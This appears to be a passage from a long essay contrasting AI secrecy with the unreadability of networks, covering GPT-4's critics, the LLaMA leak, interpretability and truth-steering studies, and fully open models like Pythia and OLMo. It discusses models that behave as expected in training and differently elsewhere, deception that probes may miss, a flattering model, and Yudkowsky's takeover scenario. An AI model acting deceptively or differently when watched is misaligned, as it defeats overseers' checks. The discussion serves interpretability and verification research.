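Some of the letter's requests concern secrecy. It asked for AI systems to become both "interpretable" and "transparent", listing the two separately. It also asked for the pause to be "public and verifiable". Verifying a pause is much easier than verifying a model, because an inspector can find out whether a company is running a large training job without understanding what the network learns from it. The letter also called for safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". But even with complete access, the auditors would know only as much as the models' creators, who, according to the letter, did not understand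 them either.

Within about a week, Marcus put his name to two claims with opposite implications about whether publication would help. He argued in his essay that only Microsoft and OpenAI could act on the risks, because they had shut everyone else out. Publication would have ended that monopoly. According to the letter, even the creators did not understand their systems, and publication would not have changed that. If OpenAI could in fact read GPT-4, the letter was wrong and the essay greatly understated the problem, because the company was hiding knowledge that everyone else lacked.

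A critic could hold both positions, because a company can limit the damage a model does without understanding it, by retraining it, filtering its answers or switching it off. On this reading, Microsoft and OpenAI held all the available controls, but those controls were poor. Marcus wrote in the essay that there was no clear measure of the systems' safety or of how to constrain them. He may also have signed the letter without agreeing with every phrase in it. But his demand looks odd alongside the letter, because he asked for transparency and kept a shutdown as a fallback, as if transparency might be enough. If the letter was right, OpenAI could have published everything and the public would still have faced a system that nobody understood.

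### Yudkowsky's inscrutable arrays

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI for two decades, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In an article for TIME on March 29, he called for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs. His main argument was roughly that somebody would eventually build an AI much more intelligent than people. Surviving this, he wrote, would require precision, preparation and new scientific insight, and "probably not having AI systems composed of giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". In his view, nobody knew how to make such a system care about human beings, and one that did not care would use the world, including people, for its own purposes, killing everyone.

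The arrays are the network's weights and the numbers it calculates from them. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had any idea how to decode what goes on in them. This argument does not depend on OpenAI's secrecy and would be the same if the company had published GPT-4 in full.

If OpenAI could read its model, its engineers could check whether a system had dangerous aims before they released it, but they might find such aims and not know how to remove them. Bowman lists two separate gaps in the science. Researchers had no reliable technique for steering a language model's behaviour, and they could not yet interpret its inner workings. Yudkowsky's conclusion draws on both gaps, so filling one would weaken it without refuting it.

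The article also makes an argument about consciousness, which depends more directly on unreadability. Yudkowsky thought that current models were probably just imitating the talk of self-awareness in their training data, but that no one could be sure because so little was known about their internals. If engineers could read GPT-4, they might at least be able to settle whether it was imitating.

Yudkowsky discussed both secrecy and unreadability in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman the same month. He noted that outsiders did not know GPT-4's architecture, and he thought OpenAI was right not to reveal it. He strongly opposed open-sourcing GPT-4 or anything like it, because he believed this would use up the time left before a catastrophe. He suggested that OpenAI rename itself "Closed AI" and sell its models to businesses, out of the public eye. Marcus wanted OpenAI to open up because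 its systems were dangerous and poorly understood, while Yudkowsky, who had the same worries in a more extreme form, wanted it to disclose even less.

Yudkowsky also told Fridman that people knew far more about the architecture of the human brain than about what happens inside the GPT models, even though every number in the models is there to read. He was describing something close to the imaginary case in which OpenAI publishes everything. He supposed that GPT-4 had basically the same architecture as GPT-3 and about 20 times the training compute. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, using roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. On the leaked figures, GPT-4 used about 70 times as many operations and was a mixture of experts. Yudkowsky may therefore have been quite wrong about how OpenAI built GPT-4, but correcting him would not have affected his argument.

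He thought training data could help with one question, that of machine consciousness. He proposed using GPT-3 to find every discussion of consciousness in a training set, removing them all, and training a model of GPT-4's size on the rest. Researchers could then ask the new model about its inner life, knowing that it had no human accounts to copy. He did not think the result would be conclusive, but researchers could get some evidence about a model's nature by controlling its data, without reading the network.

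Yudkowsky's wording was too strong in one respect, because by early 2023 researchers could decode a few things. Bowman cites a study in which researchers found an internal record of the state of the board in models that had learned a board game only from lists of moves. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a forum post replying to the argument, grants that the raw numbers are unintelligible but questions whether they are the reason models are hard to understand. If the difficulty comes from how much a model has learned, an equally capable system made of other parts might be just as hard to read. Yudkowsky kept using the phrase. He repeated that nobody could decode the matrices in a discussion later in 2023 with Marcus and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Aaronson posted on his blog.

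### The specialists' version

Bowman's survey, which appeared in April 2023, is the most careful statement from that spring of the claim that nobody could read large language models. He presented it as a summary of views shared fairly widely among the researchers developing these models, mostly in private laboratories. It is better evidence than an outsider's complaint because those researchers had the model files.

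He gave several reasons. Researchers could test whether a model represented a few specific kinds of information, such as the relations between colours, but no technique could satisfactorily show "what kinds of knowledge, reasoning, or goals" lay behind an answer. The networks had hundreds of billions of connections, and a model used some of them many times while processing a single text. Several methods that had seemed to give insight later turned out to be severely misleading. Asking a model to explain its reasoning did not solve the problem either, because the explanation did not reliably match the process that produced the answer.

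The argument from size is the most open to dispute. Bowman thought any precise explanation of a model's behaviour was bound to be too complex for a human to understand. That may well be true of a complete explanation, but a rougher account of a network might be enough to show, say, whether it was lying, just as physicists can explain the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. The record of misleading methods is more worrying for anyone who wants to verify a model, because it means researchers can believe they have read a network when they have not.

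Bowman also explained why testing alone could not make up for this. More capable models are better at recognising the circumstances in which they are trained, so they are more likely to learn to behave as expected in those circumstances and differently elsewhere. In another part of the survey, he said that developers generally no longer disclosed how they trained their newest models, but he did not give this secrecy as a reason why experts could not interpret them.

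Bowman's account of what insiders believed is evidence against the idea that OpenAI could read GPT-4 and kept this secret. So is a statement by OpenAI's researchers that they had "not yet developed human-understandable explanations" for particular outputs. ChatGPT supplied that quotation to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), and a person at OpenAI confirmed that the chatbot's account was accurate.

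The imaginary cases divide the critics' claims about GPT-4 like this:

| Claim | OpenAI publishes everything, but nobody can read the network | OpenAI can read the network, but tells nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot examine the training data for bias | False | True |
| Outsiders cannot replicate the results | False | True |
| Only OpenAI and Microsoft can act on the risks | False | True |
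| Outsiders cannot predict its failures | Mostly true | True |
| Not even its creators understand it | True | False |
| Nobody knows how to make such a system care about people | True | Possibly still true |

The open letter also contains a claim that depends on neither secrecy nor unreadability. The signatories asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation, and answered that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". This objection would apply even to a company that published everything and understood its model perfectly, because its leaders would still be unelected.

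### The case for joining the two arguments

It sometimes makes sense to combine the arguments from secrecy and unreadability. Research that might make networks readable needs networks to study, and a developer that withholds its weights limits research on its model to people it chooses. Vice quotes William Falcon, the chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, asking how ethical researchers were supposed to suggest fixes when GPT-4 went wrong. Interpretability is also a small enough field for exclusion to matter. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, estimates that the field has about 0.1 percent as many people as work on making AI more capable, and 0.01 percent as much funding. These are guesses, but if they are roughly right, a few dozen more researchers would make a difference. On this view, secrecy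 prolongs unreadability, which is a charitable reading of Schmidt's "extend".

The distinction between secrecy and unreadability may also seem unimportant to someone deciding whether to use the model. A hospital manager in 2023 had to trust OpenAI whether the company was unwilling or unable to explain GPT-4. She could not easily tell which it was, because a company says very little in either case.

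These are good reasons for outsiders to want the weights, but secrecy and unreadability are still separate problems with different remedies. OpenAI could have published its files within days, whereas Yudkowsky guessed in his interview with Fridman that the science needed to read them might take 30 or 40 years, even if half of today's physicists switched to it. A legislature that confused the two problems could force a company to publish and wrongly believe that it had made the model checkable. A company could use the same confusion to argue that releasing the data is pointless because nobody understands these networks, although Nomic's map of the GPT-2 collection shows that released data can be useful.

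If OpenAI withholds test results, the hospital manager has to trust its honesty, though an inspector could check the results for her. If nobody can read the network, honesty isn't enough, because OpenAI may be wrong about the network without knowing it, and an inspector might look through every file without finding the mistake.

The argument about research is stronger, but it fits Falcon's question better than it fits the critics' other requests. Schmidt wanted the training data, and Marcus wanted that as well as the model's size, architecture, energy use and number of processors. Researchers who study what a network computes mainly need its weights, which neither Schmidt nor Marcus mentioned. They do not need GPT-4's weights in particular if what they learn from one network carries over to others. Other developers had already released the weights of large language models by March 2023, so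 researchers could begin without waiting for OpenAI.

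## LLaMA: published weights and what could be checked with them

On February 24, 2023, eighteen days before OpenAI released GPT-4, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta meant to share the weights only with researchers it had approved, but by the time GPT-4 appeared, anyone could download all four sets. LLaMA was weaker than GPT-4, but it gives a fair idea of what GPT-4's critics could have done if OpenAI had published that model's weights.

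In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta wrote that few researchers had full access to large models, which had limited their "ability to understand how and why these large language models work" and slowed progress on bias, toxicity and false information. Meta thus hoped that less secrecy would reduce the unreadability. It also argued that small models would help, because more laboratories could afford to experiment on them. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-weight version could run on a single graphics processor and beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although GPT-3 was more than ten times larger.

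The licence allowed only noncommercial research. Academics, government bodies, civil-society groups and industrial laboratories could apply for access, and Meta decided case by case. This arrangement lasted about a week, until a download of the models appeared on the forum 4chan on March 3, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A Meta spokesperson told the news site CyberScoop that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness (*Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*).

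### What outsiders held and what they lacked

Even without the weights, the public would have known much more about LLaMA than about GPT-4, because Meta's paper covered nearly every item on OpenAI's list of things withheld:

| Item | GPT-4 | Largest LLaMA model |
|---|---|---|
| Size and design | Withheld | 65.2 billion weights in 80 layers, with changes to the standard design listed |
| Hardware | Withheld | 2,048 A100 processors for about 21 days |
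| Training compute | Withheld | About 5.5 × 10²³ operations, from the published size and token count |
| Carbon footprint | Withheld | An estimated 173 tonnes of carbon dioxide |
| Training data | Described in a sentence | Seven sources with their shares; assembled text withheld |
| Weights | Withheld | Shared with approved researchers, then leaked |

LLaMA's compute can be estimated without leaked information by applying the same rule used for GPT-4, six operations per weight per token, to 1.4 trillion tokens. The result is about a fortieth of GPT-4's compute based on the leaked figures.

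Meta described LLaMA's training data in fair detail. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 67 percent of the text, and C4, a cleaned-up collection from the same archive, another 15 percent. Wikipedia, books, and code from GitHub each made up 4.5 percent. The rest was scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Meta also named its two book collections, Project Gutenberg, which holds public-domain books, and Books3. Sutskever had not said whether GPT-4's data contained pirated material, but anyone with the same question about LLaMA could look up what was in Books3, which was part of a public dataset.

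Meta did not publish the text it used to train LLaMA. It had taken five snapshots of Common Crawl from between 2017 and 2020, removed duplicate lines, non-English pages and low-quality pages, and then discarded pages that a classifier scored as too unlike those Wikipedia uses as references. Outsiders could follow these steps, but they would have made some small choices differently and produced a somewhat different collection. They could not search Meta's collection for a test question or for Adam Kalai's birthday. A few other developers published the assembled text along with their weights.

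### Repeating Meta's tests

Two laboratories that test LLaMA a year apart are testing the same model, so they can check the developer's results. Sasha Luccioni had said she could not check OpenAI's results for GPT-4.

Meta had tested its models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. It reported that the smallest LLaMA gave true answers 33 percent of the time and scored 29 percent on a combined measure of truth and informativeness, which stops a model from scoring well by answering "I have no comment" to everything. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) reran the test in the Harvard study *Inference-Time Intervention* and got 31.6 and 30.5 percent. The small differences are unsurprising, and the rerun confirmed that the model did badly.

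Parts of such a test could not be repeated with the weights alone. Meta scored the TruthfulQA answers with specially trained models accessed through OpenAI's API, so checking the open model depended partly on closed ones. For its toxicity test, Meta had LLaMA complete about 100,000 prompts and scored the results with Perspective, an outside service. Touvron and colleagues warned that they did not control Perspective's pipeline, which made their scores hard to compare with earlier ones. They also wrote that their tests for bias and toxicity were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks", but the published weights let other people run more tests.

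### Retraining LLaMA for $600

The weights also allowed outsiders to train LLaMA further. On March 13, the day before GPT-4's release, a group at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) explained in *Alpaca* that academics had struggled to study instruction-following models because no easily accessible one came close to the closed models in ability.

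Taori and colleagues took 175 examples of instructions and answers written by people and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model of the GPT-3.5 generation, write 52,000 similar ones for less than $500. They then made Alpaca by training LLaMA to imitate the answers, which took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's reply 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. This was a small test judged by the model's own makers, and Taori and colleagues acknowledged that it might be limited in scale and diversity. They also found that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which has not been the capital since 1974.

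Outsiders could measure what Alpaca's additional training had done because they had both the base model and the training examples. In Li and colleagues' TruthfulQA results, the smallest LLaMA had a combined score of 30.5 percent and Alpaca 32.5, so imitating 52,000 answers had barely made it more truthful. Vicuna, a chatbot that a different team had trained from the same LLaMA model, scored 51.5. The differences among the three scores must come from the later training, since Alpaca and Vicuna both started from that model. Nobody outside OpenAI could make this comparison for GPT-4, because the company did not offer the base model to the public.

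### How Alpaca checks a price

Measuring a model before and after training examines only its inputs and outputs. Researchers who have the weights can also run the network on their own computers and record or alter its internal activity, meaning the numbers it calculates between input and output. In May 2023, Wu, Geiger and colleagues used this method in *Interpretability at Scale* to find out how Alpaca performs one very simple task.

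Wu and colleagues told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave it a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85 percent of the time. They wrote down four procedures Alpaca might be following. All four always give the right answer, so Alpaca's correct answers could not show which of them, if any, it used.

To decide between the procedures, Wu and colleagues swapped parts of Alpaca's activity between prompts. Suppose one prompt has limits of $2 and $6 and a price of $4, so the answer is yes. Another has limits of $5 and $9 and a price of $3, which is too low. If Alpaca checks the lower limit as a separate step, some part of its activity should record the result of that check. Copying this part from the second prompt into the first should make Alpaca answer no, even though the first prompt still gives a price of $4. A procedure's score is the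 share of swaps after which Alpaca gave the answer the procedure predicts.

The difficulty lay in finding the right part to copy. At each layer, Alpaca represents each piece of the text with 4,096 numbers, and the result of a check may be spread over many of them. Wu and colleagues therefore trained an algorithm to find the combination of numbers that made the swaps work best, and compared the results with those of a randomly chosen combination:

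| Procedure | Best score | Score with a random combination |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the price is above the lower limit, then use the upper limit | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Check the price against each limit, then combine the two results | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Compare the price's distance from the midpoint with half the width of the range | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Treat the two limits as a single range | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

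Alpaca seems to check the price against each limit separately. The finding also held when the task changed. The combination that Wu and colleagues had found with one pair of limits scored 0.95 on another pair. It scored 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the instruction, and 0.83 when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

The price-check result is convincing largely because of these extra tests, since a search this flexible can find patterns that mean nothing. Wu and colleagues ran the same search on a LLaMA network with random weights, which could not do the task at all, and still found combinations that scored up to 0.69. Those scores fell to zero when the prompts changed. Bowman had warned a month earlier that several methods for interpreting networks had turned out to be misleading, and the random-weights test shows how that can happen.

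The price check falls far short of verifying alignment. Wu and colleagues pointed out that a failed search does not prove that a procedure is absent, because the network may represent it in a form the search cannot find. Researchers can also test only the procedures they think of. That is manageable for a price check, which has few plausible procedures and a known right answer. To check whether Alpaca would ever deceive a user, researchers would first have to describe deception as precisely as "the price is above the lower limit". Verification requires ruling deception out, but Alpaca might still be deceptive even if the search found nothing.

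### Shifting LLaMA towards the truth

Li and colleagues, who had repeated Meta's truthfulness test, looked inside the model for something closer to honesty. They mainly studied the smallest LLaMA, which has 32 layers with 32 "attention heads" each. An attention head carries information from one part of the text to another. The researchers gave the model 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, with each answer labelled true or false, and recorded every head's activity at the end of the answer. For each head they then trained a "probe", a simple classifier that predicts whether an answer is true from that head's activity alone.

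Many of the probes did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3 percent of the time on pairs it was not trained on. LLaMA's own answers were true less than a third of the time. Li and colleagues concluded that the network contains information about what is true that its replies often do not reflect.

A probe shows only that some activity goes along with truth, and the network might make no use of it. To test for an effect, Li and colleagues altered the activity while the model was writing. They chose the 48 heads with the best probes and worked out, for each, the direction from its average activity on false answers to its average on true ones. Then they pushed the head in that direction:

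x → x + ασθ

Here x is the head's activity, θ is the direction, σ is how much the activity normally varies along that direction, and α is the strength of the push, which they set to 15. The push raised Alpaca's combined score for truth and informativeness from 32.5 to 65.1 percent, and Vicuna's from 51.5 to 74.0. In a separate comparison on LLaMA itself, pushing in a random direction barely changed the score (30.5 to 31.2), while pushing in their best direction raised it to 42.3. So the activity they located does influence whether the model states the truth.

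How much the push helps is less clear. If it is too strong, the model starts to avoid mistakes by answering "I have no comment", and the combined score falls again. On two other sets of factual questions, the same directions improved LLaMA's accuracy by 4.7 and 1.5 percentage points. A simpler method, first showing LLaMA some sample questions with truthful answers, scored 49.5 percent, compared with 43.5 for the internal push. Anyone with API access to a model can do that. Li and colleagues wrote that their technique was not "anywhere near sufficient" to ensure truthful answers, and they did not claim to understand what the push does inside the network.

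Even the best such probe was wrong about one answer in six, too often for an examiner to use it to rule out lying. A more basic problem is that TruthfulQA tests popular misconceptions, which a model gets wrong by repeating what people commonly write. Deliberate deception might look quite different inside the model. To train a probe for it, researchers would need examples in which they already knew the model was lying. They would also need to know that the probe worked on lies unlike those examples before they could trust it.

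Both studies nevertheless needed access to the weights. OpenAI's API did not show GPT-4's internal activity or let customers change it, so nobody outside the company could have tried either experiment on GPT-4.

### Whether LLaMA had any alignment to verify

A defender of OpenAI could object that LLaMA was a poor stand-in for GPT-4. The leaked models were text predictors that Meta had not trained to refuse harmful requests or to be honest with users. Alpaca was trained only to imitate another model's answers, and Taori and colleagues said they had not designed adequate safety measures for it. If nobody had tried to align these models, the failure to verify their alignment is unsurprising.

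Nobody could have used LLaMA to check whether training on human ratings works as well as OpenAI said. But even a text predictor has tendencies that matter to its users. Touvron and colleagues asked the largest LLaMA whom a pronoun referred to in sentences about people at work. For "his", "him" and "he", it was right 72.1 percent of the time overall, but only 63.3 percent when the pronoun referred to someone in a job held mostly by women. Nobody had deliberately trained LLaMA to have this gap, and readers could not have learned of it from the list of data sources.

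Meta itself largely answered the objection in July 2023, when it published Llama 2-Chat and gave outsiders the weights of models it had tried to align. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the chat models, which had between 7 and 70 billion weights. Meta had trained them with human feedback, the same general approach that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT and GPT-4.

Researchers could do everything with Llama 2-Chat that they had done with LLaMA. Li and colleagues, for example, released a version of the smallest Llama 2-Chat with their push towards truth built permanently into the weights. But training on human feedback only changes the values of the weights, and the file contains no explanation of what the changes do. An examiner could ask Llama 2-Chat thousands of questions, compare it with its base model and probe its activity, and still have no method for establishing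 what it would do in a situation that nobody had tried. Showing that something is absent from a network, which Wu and colleagues described as difficult, is just as difficult when the developer has tried to align the network.

### More examiners, but no recall

While researchers studied LLaMA, politicians and policy experts argued about whether its weights should have been available at all. Advocates of openness argued that a larger and more varied group would find faults that a developer and its partners will miss. Guzman (2023), in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I. research*, reported that some researchers wanted outside scrutiny for this reason, and that supporters of open research expected the leak to push developers into building safeguards. Critics replied that open release would also make the models easier to misuse.

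US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley sided with the critics. They wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They asked how Meta had assessed the risks of releasing LLaMA, and named spam, fraud, malware and harassment among the possible harms. MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release* quotes their main argument, that once such models are public they "will always be available to bad actors". Experts who spoke to VentureBeat considered the letter a threat to open-source AI, and Zuckerberg reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach" at a staff meeting (*Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*).

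The senators were right that nobody can recall published weights. If OpenAI learns that GPT-4 gives a dangerous answer, it can replace the model on its servers, and every customer gets the new version. Meta can publish a better LLaMA, but it cannot delete the old one from other people's computers. Taori and colleagues at Stanford took down Alpaca's public demonstration, partly because its content filters were inadequate. By then they had published the 52,000 examples and the training recipe, so anyone with the leaked LLaMA weights and $100 could make a similar model without any filter. They had foreseen this and judged that the benefits to research outweighed the risks.

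Publishing a model's weights helps people find its faults but makes it harder to correct them in every copy. How to weigh these effects depends a good deal on how dangerous the model is. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the main risk came from what nobody yet knew about the models. In a newsletter quoted by CyberScoop, he wrote that each additional public model meant "rolling the dice on someone discovering a genuinely dangerous feature". An advocate of openness could answer that this is a reason to have more people looking, but that answer works only if the first person to find the feature reports it and users then replace the model.

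Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought the leak had produced the worst of both outcomes. He told CyberScoop that the general public still had little access to LLaMA, while anyone with bad intentions could get it. He may have been slightly too pessimistic, since approved researchers also had the weights. Still, the leak probably increased the risks more than the scrutiny, because few laboratories equipped to do work like Wu's or Li's were among those Meta had turned away or not yet approved.

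In August 2025 OpenAI also published the weights of its gpt-oss models, again without the training data. Outsiders can rerun, retrain and probe gpt-oss-120b as they did LLaMA, but they have learned little about GPT-4 from it because it is a different network.

### A language model reads raw weights

Wu and Li studied the activity of running networks. Neither tried to understand a network by reading its weights, which for the smallest LLaMA would mean reading 6.7 billion numbers. In November 2026, four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had an AI try this with small networks. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell what a small network did from its weights alone, and the researchers thought this "might be a big deal" for interpretability.

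In one experiment, they trained four small networks to play simplified versions of the video games Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. They gave Astra the weights of each network as text and asked which game it played. Astra could not run code or use a calculator. It named all four correctly, and for Breakout, whose network had 17,253 weights, it reported 99 percent confidence.

Critics thought the puzzle was easier than it looked. The networks received each game as a grid, and the prompt labelled the inputs with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects". In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of code to map the squares that each network gave the most weight to. The agent map for Breakout showed a horizontal line at the bottom, where the player's paddle moves, and the map of moving objects for Pac-Man showed the maze.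 Goedecke thought most people could name at least three of the games from these pictures. He called it neat, but not especially impressive, that Astra had done the arithmetic without running code.

Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, gave the same prompts to a much smaller model. The model took about an hour per game and correctly identified Breakout, Pong and Pac-Man with 72 to 88 percent confidence, but was still working on Freeway when he published. This makes the original result more credible, since someone else could reproduce most of it at home. It also supports Goedecke's view that the puzzle was fairly easy.

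Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, sorted the eight MIT experiments by the strength of their evidence. He praised the team for publishing every prompt and reply, but noted that some of the claims about reading weights rested on three or four correct answers to problems the team had designed. A test on three tiny language models impressed him more. Astra had to identify the attention heads that copy earlier text from the weights alone, and its answers matched the team's measurements in all three models, with no false positives. Astra did read the weights in this test, but the result is limited because it used a method that human researchers had already published for finding these heads.

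The most useful result involved Qwen3.5-0.8B, a published language model that often gets stuck repeating itself. Here Astra could run code and test the model a limited number of times. It traced the repetition to a pattern in two layers and corrected it by changing 0.016 percent of the weights. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent, mainly because far fewer answers reached the length limit. Maier pointed out that the change removed an obstacle and did not make the model better at mathematics. Goedecke thought a competent human researcher would have taken the same steps, and the model's documentation already included a warning about the loops. Even so, the result supports the case for openness, because people outside the company found the cause of a fault and repaired it, which they could not have done through an API.

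Only one of the experiments tested for the kind of disposition that matters for alignment. The MIT team asked Astra to identify a language model that flatters its users. Astra failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. The researchers then let it see attention patterns, which show what parts of a text each head draws on, for texts it chose. With these, Astra identified the flattering model in three out of three pairs. Maier noted that random guessing would do as well one time in eight.

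Even if the three successes were not luck, Astra got them by observing the models processing particular texts, as Wu and Li had done with Alpaca and LLaMA. Its task was also easier than a real examiner's, because it had only two models to choose between and a known disposition, flattery, to look for. Someone examining Llama 2-Chat would have one model and would not know which bad disposition, if any, to look for.

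## Models published with their training data and code

Meta described the sources of LLaMA's training text but did not publish the text itself. The developer of a "fully open" model publishes the weights, the training data and the training code. Few developers do this. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. In his Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), Nathan Lambert gave four examples of developers who disclose more, including the research group EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit. Their models are the nearest equivalent to a fully disclosed GPT-4.

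### Pythia and the OLMo series

EleutherAI released Pythia in April 2023, the month after GPT-4 came out. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes. The developers trained each size twice, once on a public collection of English text called the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicates. The eight models trained on each version received the same text in the same order. The developers also saved each model at 154 points during training and published a tool that shows exactly which text the model had been trained on by each point.

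Ai2 began its OLMo series the following year. *OLMo* (2024) argues that scientists need full access to models to study their biases and risks. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the second generation, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the third.

| Release | Date | Weights | Training text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | April 2023 | 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion |
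| OLMo | February 2024 | 1 and 7 billion | At least 2 trillion |
| OLMo 2 | November 2024 (7 and 13 billion), March 2025 (32 billion) | 7, 13 and 32 billion | Up to 6 trillion |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | About 6 trillion |
| Olmicro | November 2026 | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 0.6 to 5.3 trillion |

With Olmo 3, Ai2 published the text from every stage of training, including the pairs of preferred and rejected answers from post-training. Its latest language models, announced in *Introducing Olmicro* on November 30, 2026, are smaller and made for researchers with modest hardware. Ai2 presents them as a modern version of Pythia, whose largest model does no better than chance on a standard knowledge test. The new models come with 1,707 checkpoints, or saved stages of training.

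### Tracing an answer to the training text

Ai2 also built OLMoTrace, a tool that shows where the wording of a model's answer occurs in its training text. For the largest OLMo 2 model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds per answer. Reading the whole text each time would be too slow, so Liu, Blanton and colleagues (*OLMoTrace*, 2025) sorted every position in it in advance, alphabetically by the text that follows. The tool can then look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary, halving the remaining range about 40 times.

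Liu and colleagues give the example of an answer containing the words "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," (comma included). OLMoTrace processes the answer in five steps:

1. It finds the longest runs of tokens that appear word for word in the training text. A run must consist of whole words and cannot continue past a full stop or a line break. The Space Needle phrase qualifies.
2. It keeps the most distinctive runs, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To score a run, it multiplies together the overall frequencies of the run's tokens. Long runs with rare words get the lowest scores, and these are the ones it keeps.
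3. It fetches up to ten documents that contain each run, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges runs that overlap, and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by the words they share with the question and the full answer, with rare words counting for more.

The user then sees the Space Needle phrase highlighted, next to the documents that contain it. She can open one and usually find the address of the original web page, which helps her decide whether to trust it.

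Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document does not prove what caused the answer and is not evidence that the answer is true. The training text probably states the Space Needle's origin in many wordings, and the model may have learned the fact from those. It might write the same sentence even if Ai2 had removed every exact match before training. A false answer can also match a web page that contains the same error. The ranking of documents is also rough. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the results, it rated the top document as on topic for only 63 percent of answers.

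Word-for-word matching also misses a lot. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments by the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 model and found little copying overall. Of the copied tokens, 86 percent were in the model's reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation and only about 1 percent in its decision. The decision is presumably the shortest part, which would account for some of the gap, but the matches still reveal little about why the model decided as it did. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on pieces of code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method at finding the source of pieces longer than 15 tokens, because every new name interrupted the match.

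Searching the training text is still useful for finding out whether it contains something at all. Anyone can look up how often Adam Kalai's birthday appears in the training text of an OLMo model, but nobody outside DeepSeek can do this for DeepSeek-V3, which got the date wrong three times.

### What Pythia showed about memory

A model sometimes repeats its training text word for word, which matters if the text is private or copyrighted. Biderman and colleagues wanted to know whether a model is more likely to memorise text that comes late in training. They had some reason to expect this, because the model has less time to blend that text with the rest. If they were right, a developer could protect sensitive text by placing it early.

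"Pythia: A Suite for Analyzing Large Language Models Across Training and Scaling" tested whether a model is more likely to memorise passages it sees late in training. The 12-billion-weight Pythia model was given the first 32 tokens of each of the roughly 146 million passages it had trained on. A passage counted as memorised if the model produced the next 32 tokens exactly. The paper then counted the memorised passages in each successive batch of training text. If the model had memorised late passages more often, the counts would have risen towards the end.

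The counts closely followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern of events that occur at random at a constant rate, like calls arriving at a switchboard. A passage's place in the order made almost no difference, so a developer cannot protect a passage by moving it. Biderman and colleagues admitted that they had chosen the figure of 32 tokens more or less arbitrarily. To do the experiment, they needed both the weights and the text in its training order.

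Another of their experiments is relevant to the example of Kalai's birthday. They tested the models on arithmetic and trivia questions at different checkpoints, and counted how often the relevant numbers or names had appeared in the training text up to then. About 45 percent of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to do better on questions whose numbers or names had appeared more often. Smaller models mostly showed no such pattern, and they rarely answered correctly anyway. This fits Kalai and colleagues' theory that models guess at facts that were rare in their training text, and it means that someone with that text can roughly predict which facts a model will get wrong.

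### Which complaints of March 2023 full disclosure would have met

Sasha Luccioni objected that she could not verify or replicate OpenAI's results. With a fully open model, an outsider can do both, and can also train the model again from scratch. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days to train on 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at market rates. This figure excludes the research that led to the final recipe, but a replicator doesn't need to repeat that research. The smallest Olmicro model takes about a day to pre-train on a single eight-processor machine.

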